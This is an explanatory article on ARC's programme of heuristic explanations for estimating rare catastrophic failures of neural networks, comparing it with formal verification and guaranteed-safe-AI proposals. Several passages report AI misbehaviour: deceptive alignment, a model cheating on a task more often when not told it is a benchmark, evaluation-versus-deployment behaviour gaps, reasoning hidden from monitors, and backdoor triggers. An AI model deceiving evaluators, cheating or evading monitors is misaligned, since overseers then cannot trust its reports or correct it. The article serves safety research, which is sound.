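# Heuristic explanations: verifying neural networks without human understanding

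## What is a heuristic explanation, and why would nobody need to understand it?

A heuristic explanation is a formal account of why a neural network behaves as it does, written so that an algorithm can use it to estimate a number, such as the chance that the network will produce a dangerous output. The result is a best estimate with no guarantee, and a further argument can overturn it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, has pursued the idea since 2022. It hopes to learn how often an AI system would fail badly without waiting for it to fail. Nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a large modern network.

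### Networks and sampling

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The largest models have trillions of them. An input such as a sentence or a picture enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies that list by a grid of parameters, applies a simple fixed function to the results and passes them to the next layer. Training begins with random parameters. A program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the layout, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody writes the parameters or knows beforehand what method the trained network will use.

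Developers therefore know far more about what a network does than about why. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's founder Paul Christiano (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It is easy to count how many randomly generated mathematics problems the model solves, but nobody can predict that count by analysing the arithmetic inside it. Christiano contrasts this with physics and number theory, where researchers can nearly always explain a surprising result eventually.

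This kind of counting is called Monte Carlo sampling. We run the network on random inputs and average the results. It is a very good method because it works on any network, whatever goes on inside, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. Ten thousand runs will estimate a solve rate to within about one percentage point.

Random testing is poor at ruling out rare failures. If a tester runs a million random inputs and sees no failure, the tester can conclude, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A system that answers a billion requests a day could pass this test and still fail three thousand times a day. Lowering that bound tenfold takes ten times as many runs, and someone or something has to judge the output of every run. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account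 of a two-week visit in late 2025, argues that a tested rate of one in a million is too high for a system that billions of people may use for years, and that nobody could run enough inputs to establish a rate near 10⁻³⁰.

### Good behaviour under test

Sampling also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. That assumption fails if the model can tell a test from real use. The worst case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve other aims later. More testing does not help against such a model, because it behaves well in every test. Training may even make the problem worse. Christiano argues that a system seeking the widest possible deployment would do whatever made it look aligned in evaluations, so training would reinforce that aim instead of correcting it.

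Current models respond to signs that they are being tested, though none of the evidence here amounts to deceptive alignment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

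A larger study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), suggests the opposite. It compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in comparable real use at OpenAI, and all six behaved worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the scores in opposite directions. So a model that knows it is being tested does not necessarily score better. A test score may overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real use, and the score alone does not show which.

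Developers also use other checks, such as the monitoring and adversarial audits that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists alongside fixed tests. A monitor is typically a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them. That text is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, where earlier models had reached about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An explanation that starts from a model's parameters would not depend on what the model writes.

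### Three ways past testing

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand a network by looking inside it for small circuits with recognisable jobs. A well-known example is the induction head, a pair of components in a language model. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, this circuit makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again. With enough of these circuits catalogued, a researcher might one day read a network roughly as a programmer reads code.

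A proof would show by strict deduction that the network never fails, or that its failure rate does not exceed a given limit, but ARC thinks this standard is too demanding for large networks.

A heuristic explanation describes the network's mechanism, as an interpretability researcher's account would, but in a formal language that a machine can process, as a proof does. Unlike a proof, it doesn't guarantee its conclusion. It consists of heuristic arguments, which are pieces of mathematical reasoning that each yield a best estimate and remain open to correction. A heuristic estimator takes the explanation and the quantity in question as inputs and computes the estimate. ARC also calls the explanation "advice" and writes it as π.

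Nobody has to understand the explanation for this approach to work. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that neural networks probably consist of mathematical structures far too complex for humans to understand fully, and that an explanation of a network could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. ARC wants a complete, algorithmic understanding, whereas almost all other interpretability research aims for a partial, human one. People would still have to understand why the estimator algorithm draws sound conclusions from the explanations it receives, and they could check it on networks small enough to test exhaustively.

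The estimator must also reach its answer in a way ARC calls "mechanistic", a term that has no exact definition yet. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by an ARC researcher, gives a working rule that the estimator must never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred inputs, the estimator may not conclude from this that they do so in general.

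Suppose a network takes a string of n binary digits as input, and the only available argument suggests that its average output is zero. Someone runs the network on a hundred inputs, and it returns 1 every time. A sampler would report an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would report 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred cases it has checked and keeps its estimate at zero for all the others. When n is 100, that is less than 10⁻²⁸. This answer looks perverse if the network returns 1 on every input. ARC replies that in such a case a short explanation of the fact exists, and that the estimator should change its answer only when it receives that explanation. This strictness matters because a deceptively aligned model would rely on people inferring from a hundred good outputs that all its outputs are good.

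### A catastrophe with three conditions

What structure can buy is easiest to see in a case that ARC made simple on purpose. Let M be a model and D a distribution of inputs. Let C be a catastrophe detector, a program that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other; a team of AI models that investigates each output could play this part. The average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from D is then the probability of catastrophe. ARC would like to train M to make this probability small while a second process searches for input distributions that make it large, and for that it needs a good estimate of a very small number. (A model cleverer than the detector might also fool it. ARC treats that as a separate problem.)

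Now suppose that an analysis of the detector reveals that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold of the output. Suppose also that the structure of M and D shows the conditions to be independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the chance of the others. The probability of catastrophe is the product of the three separate probabilities. If each is one in a million, the result is

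10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Each condition on its own is common enough to measure. It occurs about once in a million runs, so roughly three million runs are enough to estimate all three probabilities. A tester who knew nothing of the structure would have to wait until all three conditions held at once, which takes around 10¹⁸ runs. At a million runs a second, the first method takes three seconds and the second more than 30,000 years. These counts are rough, because one expected case is too few for a precise estimate. Estimating each probability to within 10 per cent would take a hundred times as many runs, but plain sampling would also need a hundred times as many, so the ratio between the two methods would not change. Knowing something about how each condition arises might reduce the three million further.

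The estimate depends on the conditions being independent, which the samples cannot establish. If the third condition held whenever the first two did, and otherwise held in about one run in a million as before, each condition would still show a frequency of one in a million. But the true chance of catastrophe would be 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the link. Evidence for independence has to come from the mechanism, specifically from which features of the input each condition depends on and whether anything in the network connects them. The ARC researcher's overview describes the aim as breaking a terrifying object into pieces that cannot conspire. Looking at neurons one at a time would not achieve this, because deception, like any other kind of thinking, would lie in how the parts interact.

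Engineers already reason in this style. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* observes that bridge builders use physical causes to calculate how a bridge will bear heat, traffic and storms, rather than certifying it because bridges seldom collapse. Risk assessments for nuclear plants and aircraft combine the chances of separate faults in a similar way. But a trained network has no designers who know its parts, as a bridge does, so someone has to discover its structure before anyone can multiply probabilities. In a real network, that structure will be far messier than three conditions joined by "and".

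The ARC overview describes the procedure ARC hopes to develop. During training, software would detect structure as it forms in the parameters and convert it into advice for the estimator. The estimator would use that advice and a description of the inputs the model will face to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and developers would keep training the model until the estimate was acceptably low. Nobody would need an example of the model behaving catastrophically. Most of this is still a plan, and ARC says in the overview that it does not fully understand even one non-trivial case of turning structure into advice.

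### How the programme developed

Christiano founded ARC in 2021, after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI. ARC also housed ARC Evals, a group that evaluated AI models. According to METR's biographical page *Paul Christiano*, that group became METR, now a separate organisation whose work is distinct from the research on explanations. That research took its present direction in 2022 with *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Mathematicians often treat quantities as unrelated until an argument shows otherwise, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an estimator could accept the intuitively valid uses of this habit without also accepting spurious arguments. In 2025 ARC turned to the more concrete goal of competing with sampling. It conjectures that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount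 of computation, which it calls the matching sampling principle. ARC attributes most of that year's unusually fast progress to this change. Christiano had meanwhile been technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026, keeping a part-time government role. On returning, Christiano gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. In September the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment to its board.

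## Why not prove that the network is safe?

A proof, if anyone could obtain one, would settle questions that testing leaves open. It would show that a network's outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a specified set. The set is usually infinite or much too large to check one input at a time, so a computer program reasons about the whole set at once. The proof therefore rules out even rare failures within the set, and it holds whether or not the model can recognise a test.

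### What verification tools can do now

The simplest tools compute a range for each neuron's value. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x and another computes −x, so both values also lie between −1 and 1. If a third neuron adds the two, the tool computes a range of −2 to 2 for the sum. This range is correct but loose, since the sum is always 0. Better tools pass linear formulas through the layers instead of ranges. They account for this cancellation but still lose some precision at each non-linear function. When the final bound is too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

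Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on the 3,373 questions of the main track, most of which had time limits of seconds or minutes (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

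Most of the questions are narrow, however. A typical one is whether any small change to the pixels of a correctly classified picture would change the network's answer. A proof for that picture does not apply to other pictures. Some of the control networks in the competition must satisfy a safety condition in every state they could encounter, but they have between two and six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

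The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest language models. The benchmark for transformers, the design that language models use, contained networks with only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, which classified roughly 60 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that as these methods improve, they will be able to check some individual properties of models with billions of parameters. It also notes that nobody has an adequate mathematical description of the space of texts and of changes in their meaning, so it is unclear how to specify which inputs a guarantee for a language model should cover.

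Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it with verification in mind, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One such network in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of small colour pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the pictures, a tool could prove that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range would alter the network's correct answer. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

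The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen returned at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. The winner had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The competition does not yet require tools to output proofs that a separate program could verify, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

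### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Researchers usually design a verification method from a network's architecture alone, then apply it to whatever parameters the network has. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project funded by ARC, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use what a particular network had learned. They trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs. The team then looked for proofs that a model's accuracy was at least b.

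A proof here has two parts. People write a mathematical argument that a certain calculation, applied to any network of this design, never returns more than the network's true accuracy. A computer then runs that calculation on the particular network's parameters, and the result is the lower bound b. The second part is much longer, so the number of arithmetic operations in it serves as the length of the proof. The most obvious proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million of them. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, and that number rises steeply as the inputs get longer. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least zero needs no calculation.

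To find something in between, the team first worked out how the models solved the task. A transformer's attention component gives each item in the input a weight and combines the items accordingly. In these models, raising a number by one multiplied its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number received most of the weight. A second part of the network copied the heavily weighted number to the output. A number's position in the sequence had almost no effect.

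The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. A sequence can be simplified by keeping its largest and last numbers and filling the other places so that at most one other value from the sequence appears. The team proved that if the model answers correctly on every such simplification of a sequence, it also answers correctly on the original. This reduces the number of cases to check from 64⁴ to the order of 64³. Because position hardly matters, the proof can also assume the least favourable order of the numbers without weakening its guarantee much. The team calls this the cubic proof.

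Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. For example, they treat all the numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

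The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The next step shortens the proof by a further factor of sixteen and lowers the bound by another 25 points. The last two rows differ only in how they handle a sum of two terms that share a variable. Minimizing each term separately can give the shared variable different values in the two terms, which can never happen in the network. Moving the average part of one term into the other before taking the minima doubled the bound. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. At a given length, the bounds were tighter for models that fitted the team's description of the mechanism more closely.

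A major obstacle to shortening the proofs further was that some parts of the network had no visible structure. The attention scores come from multiplying four grids of numbers together. After the team separated out the main pattern in each grid, the remainders looked like random noise. In the model the team studied most closely, the combined effect of these remainders on the scores was small. Within any row of the resulting table, the entries differed by at most 1.85, whereas raising an input number by one changes the same score by about 7.

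To save work, however, a short proof has to bound this error without multiplying the four remainders together. One method bounds the effect of each grid separately and multiplies the four bounds, which gives 43. A version that takes less computation gives 2,732, several times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so a proof that used it would establish nothing. Another method, which multiplies out some of the grids, lowers the bound to 5.67. These bounds are for a network with one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up across the layers of a network, and they suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic ones.

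### Larger and different models

Later papers applied the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a network for clock-style addition that contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a component missing from the earlier models. Previous accounts of such networks had described the MLP only by listing its output for every input. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group, a structure that can describe, for example, the symmetries of a shape. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the proved accuracy was close to the true accuracy. The proofs also helped settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, which had described different algorithms inside these networks. The new account gave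 shorter proofs of tighter bounds than either team's description.

In all this work people had to write a proof by hand for each kind of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to automate the step and tries it on TinyStories-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe what happens in many layers of a model with a single list of features. If the description is accurate to within ε at one layer, its error at the next layer is at most

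K × ε + δ,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and δ is the new error that the layer adds. The trouble is that the K's multiply. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, the bound would have to allow for an initial error growing a thousandfold, whether or not any real input had that effect. The method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers of TinyStories-33M but none for the whole model.

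### ARC's case against guarantees

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published when the compact proofs paper came out in 2024, praises the experiment but concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. This is because a proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question.

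Suppose 10,000 leftover terms in a calculation each add or subtract 0.01. Their total would be 100 in size if every term had the same sign, but is typically about 1 if the signs are unrelated. Someone writing a proof must allow for 100 unless they can rule out every arrangement in which the terms line up. In a heuristic argument, they can use the smaller figure, under the presumption of independence, until somebody points out a reason for the signs to agree.

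Proving that no such reason exists is often very hard. ARC gives the digits of π as an example. Everyone expects a tenth of them to be zeros, because nothing seems to favour one digit over another, but nobody had proved it when ARC wrote. Another example is an image network in which one neuron detects curves and feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. Researchers accept that the first neuron helps to explain the second. But to prove anything about the second, they would also have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal, and they can't do that by looking only at the connection between the two.

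The leftover grids in the maximum-finding model provide a small test of this default. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries with random numbers drawn from the same distribution, the largest difference within a row was about 1.31. The true figure, 1.85, was about four standard deviations higher, so the grids did contain some structure. Gross and colleagues suspect that training allowed larger errors where the input numbers were large. The random estimate was still much closer to the true figure than 43 or 2,732. ARC also estimated the accuracy of the same kind of model heuristically, roughly following the cubic proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. This estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

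In a safety case, though, underestimating the risk is the dangerous error. Training might line up thousands of small terms so that they produce harmful behaviour on some rare input, and an argument that presumed the terms were unrelated would then be badly wrong. A valid proof could not fail in this way. ARC hopes to search for structure so thoroughly that the conclusion becomes robust, but that is a weaker assurance than a proof. ARC also has not shown that short proofs about large networks are impossible. Its case against proofs is a judgement based on small experiments and the record of mathematics, and it is weaker for networks trained to be verifiable.

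### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that powerful AI will need guarantees anyway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that society already demands rigorous certification for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that comparably dangerous AI systems should meet a standard at least as strict. It also argues that testing cannot provide this level of assurance. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker could even give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find.

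Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee covers the AI together with the hardware and software around it, so it need not come from an analysis of the network alone. Instead of an absolute proof, the verifier could provide a sound upper bound on the probability of harm or, in some cases, an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. This last option makes the programme fairly similar to ARC's.

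The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, and suggest using definitions suited to a particular setting or combining several specifications. They also want the world model to cover every future effect that matters for safety, and to err on the side of caution. But one of their arguments against testing also applies to proofs. They observe that a self-driving car's test record may no longer be a good guide if people start to drive more aggressively around such cars. If the world model left out this change, a proof could be valid for the model but fail to hold on real roads.

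Some researchers who build formal checks for AI systems avoid having to describe the world formally. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes between verifying that an answer, such as a medical diagnosis, is right about the world and verifying that an output satisfies a stated rule given the system's inputs. The first requires a formal description of the world, and the paper's certificates cover only the second.

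ARC's approach does not need a mathematical definition of harm, because any program can serve as the catastrophe detector. It still needs a description of the inputs the model will receive, and the estimate will be too low if the detector misses some kind of harm. If the detector is itself made of neural networks, the explanation also has to cover how those networks work.

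## How can a fallible argument be made formal?

A heuristic argument often has to combine two quantities when nobody knows how they are related. The presumption of independence supplies a default. If E[X] stands for the average value of X, the default is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y],

which is exactly true when X and Y are uncorrelated. For two events, it means multiplying their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating this rule in essentially this form in 2012.

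### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. We can estimate how many pairs there are below one million from the fact that roughly one in every ln x whole numbers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about one in 14. If whether x is prime were independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding up this probability over the whole range gives about 6,250 pairs. Using the rate at one million for the whole range gives a less accurate estimate of about 5,240, because primes are more common among smaller numbers.

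The two events are related, however. If x is odd, so is x + 2. The default chance that both are odd is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but the true chance is 1/2, so this argument doubles the estimate. Considering divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. The default chance that 3 divides neither number is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But out of every three consecutive values of x, one is a multiple of 3 and another makes x + 2 a multiple of 3. The true chance is therefore 1/3, which reduces the estimate by a quarter. Each larger prime lowers it a little further.

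| Divisibility taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| By 2 | 12,490 |
| By 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,540 |
| By every prime | 8,250 |

None of these estimates relied on finding any twin primes, and the last is about 1 per cent higher than the true count of 8,169.

The same reasoning predicts that the number of pairs grows without limit, which is the twin prime conjecture. The conjecture was still unproved in September 2026, but researchers and AI systems had just improved a weaker result, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Three successive results lowered that figure to 186 within a week, the last of them by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026). Proving the conjecture would require lowering the figure to 2.

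A heuristic argument can also assign probability 1 to a false claim. Applied to x and x + 1, for example, the default predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The probability a heuristic argument produces accounts for chance, such as an unusually long stretch without primes, but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a relationship.

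Sometimes the overlooked relationship is hard to find. Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A simple independence argument gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists for n = 4 and a 0.14 per cent chance for n = 5. For n = 3, it predicts infinitely many solutions, but only about three below a million. In fact there are none, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through a particular formula, and there are no small solutions to start from. But a similar argument correctly predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has solutions. Euler conjectured in 1769 that it had none, and Noam Elkies found one in 1988. In the smallest solution, d is 422,481.

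Christiano and colleagues think such surprises are uncommon. They looked at a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them for more than three quarters of the problems. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments and had no formal standard to apply.

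Rare events are a harder test for ARC's purposes. Imagine 15 frictionless billiard balls that start at random positions on the left half of a table and move in random directions. If we treat the balls as independent, a problem with 60 changing numbers reduces to one with four, and we correctly estimate that each ball soon has an almost exactly even chance of being on either side. But we would also conclude that the small remaining bias towards the left shrinks exponentially with time t, which is much too fast. The independence assumption misses the tiny chance that all the balls start out moving almost parallel to the dividing line, in which case they may never collide and will stay on the left for a long time. That chance shrinks only as 1/t¹⁵, so it eventually accounts for nearly all the bias.

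### What a heuristic estimator must do

Mathematicians have already made proofs formal. A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and reports that the statement is true, that it is false, or that the proof fails to settle it. Christiano and colleagues defined a heuristic estimator by analogy, as an efficient program that takes a formal expression for a quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a number, which ARC now writes as G(Y | Π). Like a verifier, it doesn't look for arguments of its own, but it always gives an answer, even when it has received no arguments. It must also combine several arguments, because none of them is conclusive.

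*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a later ARC paper, gives a small example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so G should return 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given an argument that computes the first root, whose sixth decimal digit is 5, the estimate should rise to 90.5. The second root's digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate should equal the true sum.

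The definition alone is so permissive that even Monte Carlo sampling satisfies it, although ARC wants a mechanistic estimator (which it called "deductive" in 2022). Banning randomness would not be enough to exclude sampling, because a program could choose its test inputs by a fixed rule that looks random. Its averages would be just as good and would reveal just as little about their cause. *ARC paper* (Jenner, 2022) draws a related contrast with logical induction, an earlier method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A logical inductor relies on track records, so it would give the twin prime argument more weight after many similar arguments had succeeded, but it would not rate the argument as good the first time it was given it.

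Christiano and colleagues narrowed the definition by listing six properties that a reasonable estimator should have.

| Property | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number | There is nothing to estimate |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y | True averages add up in this way |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments are present | Heuristic arguments should be able to do whatever proofs can |
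| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves its estimate unchanged | Only relevant information should change a belief |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging arguments changes nothing | A repeated point contains no new information |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates | This is the default that the estimator is meant to capture |

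The fourth and sixth properties are informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that two quantities are related. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all six properties.

One simple candidate accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds proved so far. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are too complicated for anyone to prove more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each product as 1/2, so its estimates add up to 2, which breaks linearity. It also breaks the presumption of independence, which would estimate each product as 1/4.

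Another candidate estimates how likely a Boolean circuit is to output 1. Such a circuit is a network of simple logical operations, such as AND and OR, on inputs that are 0 or 1. The method works through the circuit one operation at a time and always presumes that an operation's inputs are independent. Christiano and colleagues tried this by hand on a circuit with three inputs whose last step returns 1 when two earlier results differ. The estimate was 47 per cent, but the true figure is 25 per cent, because the two earlier results depend on a shared input and usually agree. The method has no way to accept an argument about this connection, so it can't respect proofs.

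Cumulant propagation, ARC's best attempt at the time, accepts such arguments and has every property except respect for proofs. It tracks the correlations included in the arguments and sets the others to zero. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, that X and Z each have a covariance of 0.9 with Y, and that no argument includes the covariance of X with Z. If we set that covariance to zero, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. Raising every negative estimate to zero would discard the information behind it, and the simplest way of doing so breaks linearity. In this case, a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42. But for correlations among larger groups of variables, Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix that avoided an exponential increase in computing time.

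### Arguments that mislead

The list does not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, and no estimator could meet that requirement. In the twin prime table, the argument about odd numbers is sound, yet it moved the estimate from about 1,900 below the true count to about 4,300 above it. Someone who wanted to exaggerate the number of twin primes could present that argument and leave out the others.

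With longer sums, such cherry-picking can distort the estimate more. Suppose a sum has a thousand terms, half of them +1 and half −1, in no apparent pattern. The true total and the default estimate are both 0. Someone who computes only the positive terms and submits these calculations as arguments can push the estimate up to 500, even though every calculation is correct and the estimator handles each one as it should.

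Christiano and colleagues show that a debate between two opposing arguers does not necessarily solve this. Suppose that a third of the numbers in a sum are +2 and the rest are −1, so that the total is again about 0. The two sides take turns to reveal one number each. The side arguing for a high total reveals a +2 each time and the other side reveals a −1, so the estimate rises by 1 each round. In a finite sum, the second side eventually catches up, but only after nearly all the numbers have been revealed. They also construct an infinite sum in which the estimate grows for ever although the true total is finite. They conclude that anyone using arguments from an untrusted source has to consider how the source chose them, information that a heuristic estimator does not receive.

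Other arguments are spurious even when nothing has been left out. A traditional way to reason about primes is to replace them with a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x. To account for a known fact, such as that no even number above 2 is prime, we can consider only the random sets for which it is true. But Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator allowed to do this with any proven fact about the primes could reach any conclusion.

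For example, the statement "either there are fewer than 5,000 twin prime pairs below one million, or no even number from 4 to one million is prime" is true because its second half is true. But a random set would typically contain tens of thousands of even numbers, so it is far less likely to contain none above 2 than to contain fewer than 5,000 twin pairs, though both are very unlikely. Nearly all the random sets that satisfy the statement therefore do so because they have fewer than 5,000 pairs, and the estimator would conclude that the primes do too. The legitimate correction for odd numbers has the same form, since it also starts from a proven fact and treats the primes as random in every other respect. Mathematicians can easily tell which argument to reject, but they have no general rule for doing so that a program could follow.

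The paper's main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the good arguments without also accepting the bad ones. To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues start from cases where an informal argument gives an estimate μ and any large revision would astonish experts, as it would for twin primes. The estimator passes such a case if someone can write the informal argument as a formal argument π such that

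G(X | π, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ

for every choice of additional arguments π₁, …, πₙ, including ones chosen to mislead. A program could pass any fixed list of cases by storing the answers, so the test must also include cases that its designers have not seen.

No estimator could meet this standard for every quantity, as the sums above show. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the difficulty was limited to badly behaved quantities like those sums. They wrote that if a subtler kind of cherry-picking worked on quantities in general, the problem would be unsolvable and the whole project of formalising heuristic arguments would be in doubt.

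### Errors that nobody can predict

The 2024 paper tried to add a seventh requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments already give reason to think an estimate is too low, the estimator should have raised it. Probability theory has a similar rule, the law of iterated expectations. If you will learn something tomorrow that bears on a quantity, your best guess today of tomorrow's estimate is today's estimate, because if you expected tomorrow's estimate to be higher, you would raise today's.

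For a heuristic estimator, the corresponding formula is

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is some part of the full set of arguments Π. In the example of the square roots, an estimator that has seen only the first digit gives 90.5 for the sum. It should also give 90.5 when asked what it would estimate after seeing the second. The paper calls this property iterated estimation. A related but more elaborate property, called error orthogonality, rules out any estimated correlation between the error and other estimates based on some of the same arguments.

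Both properties require G to make estimates about its own output, which makes them hard to use. A programmer could add a special rule that recognises such questions and returns the required answer, but this would not improve the estimator in any other way. The properties also place no direct constraint on how G should estimate anything simple. So the paper replaced the outer G with a real average over many problems. It calls an estimator f "accurate" for a predictor X if

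E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0,

where the average runs over a specified distribution of quantities Y. This means that adding any multiple of X to f would only make its typical (mean squared) error larger.

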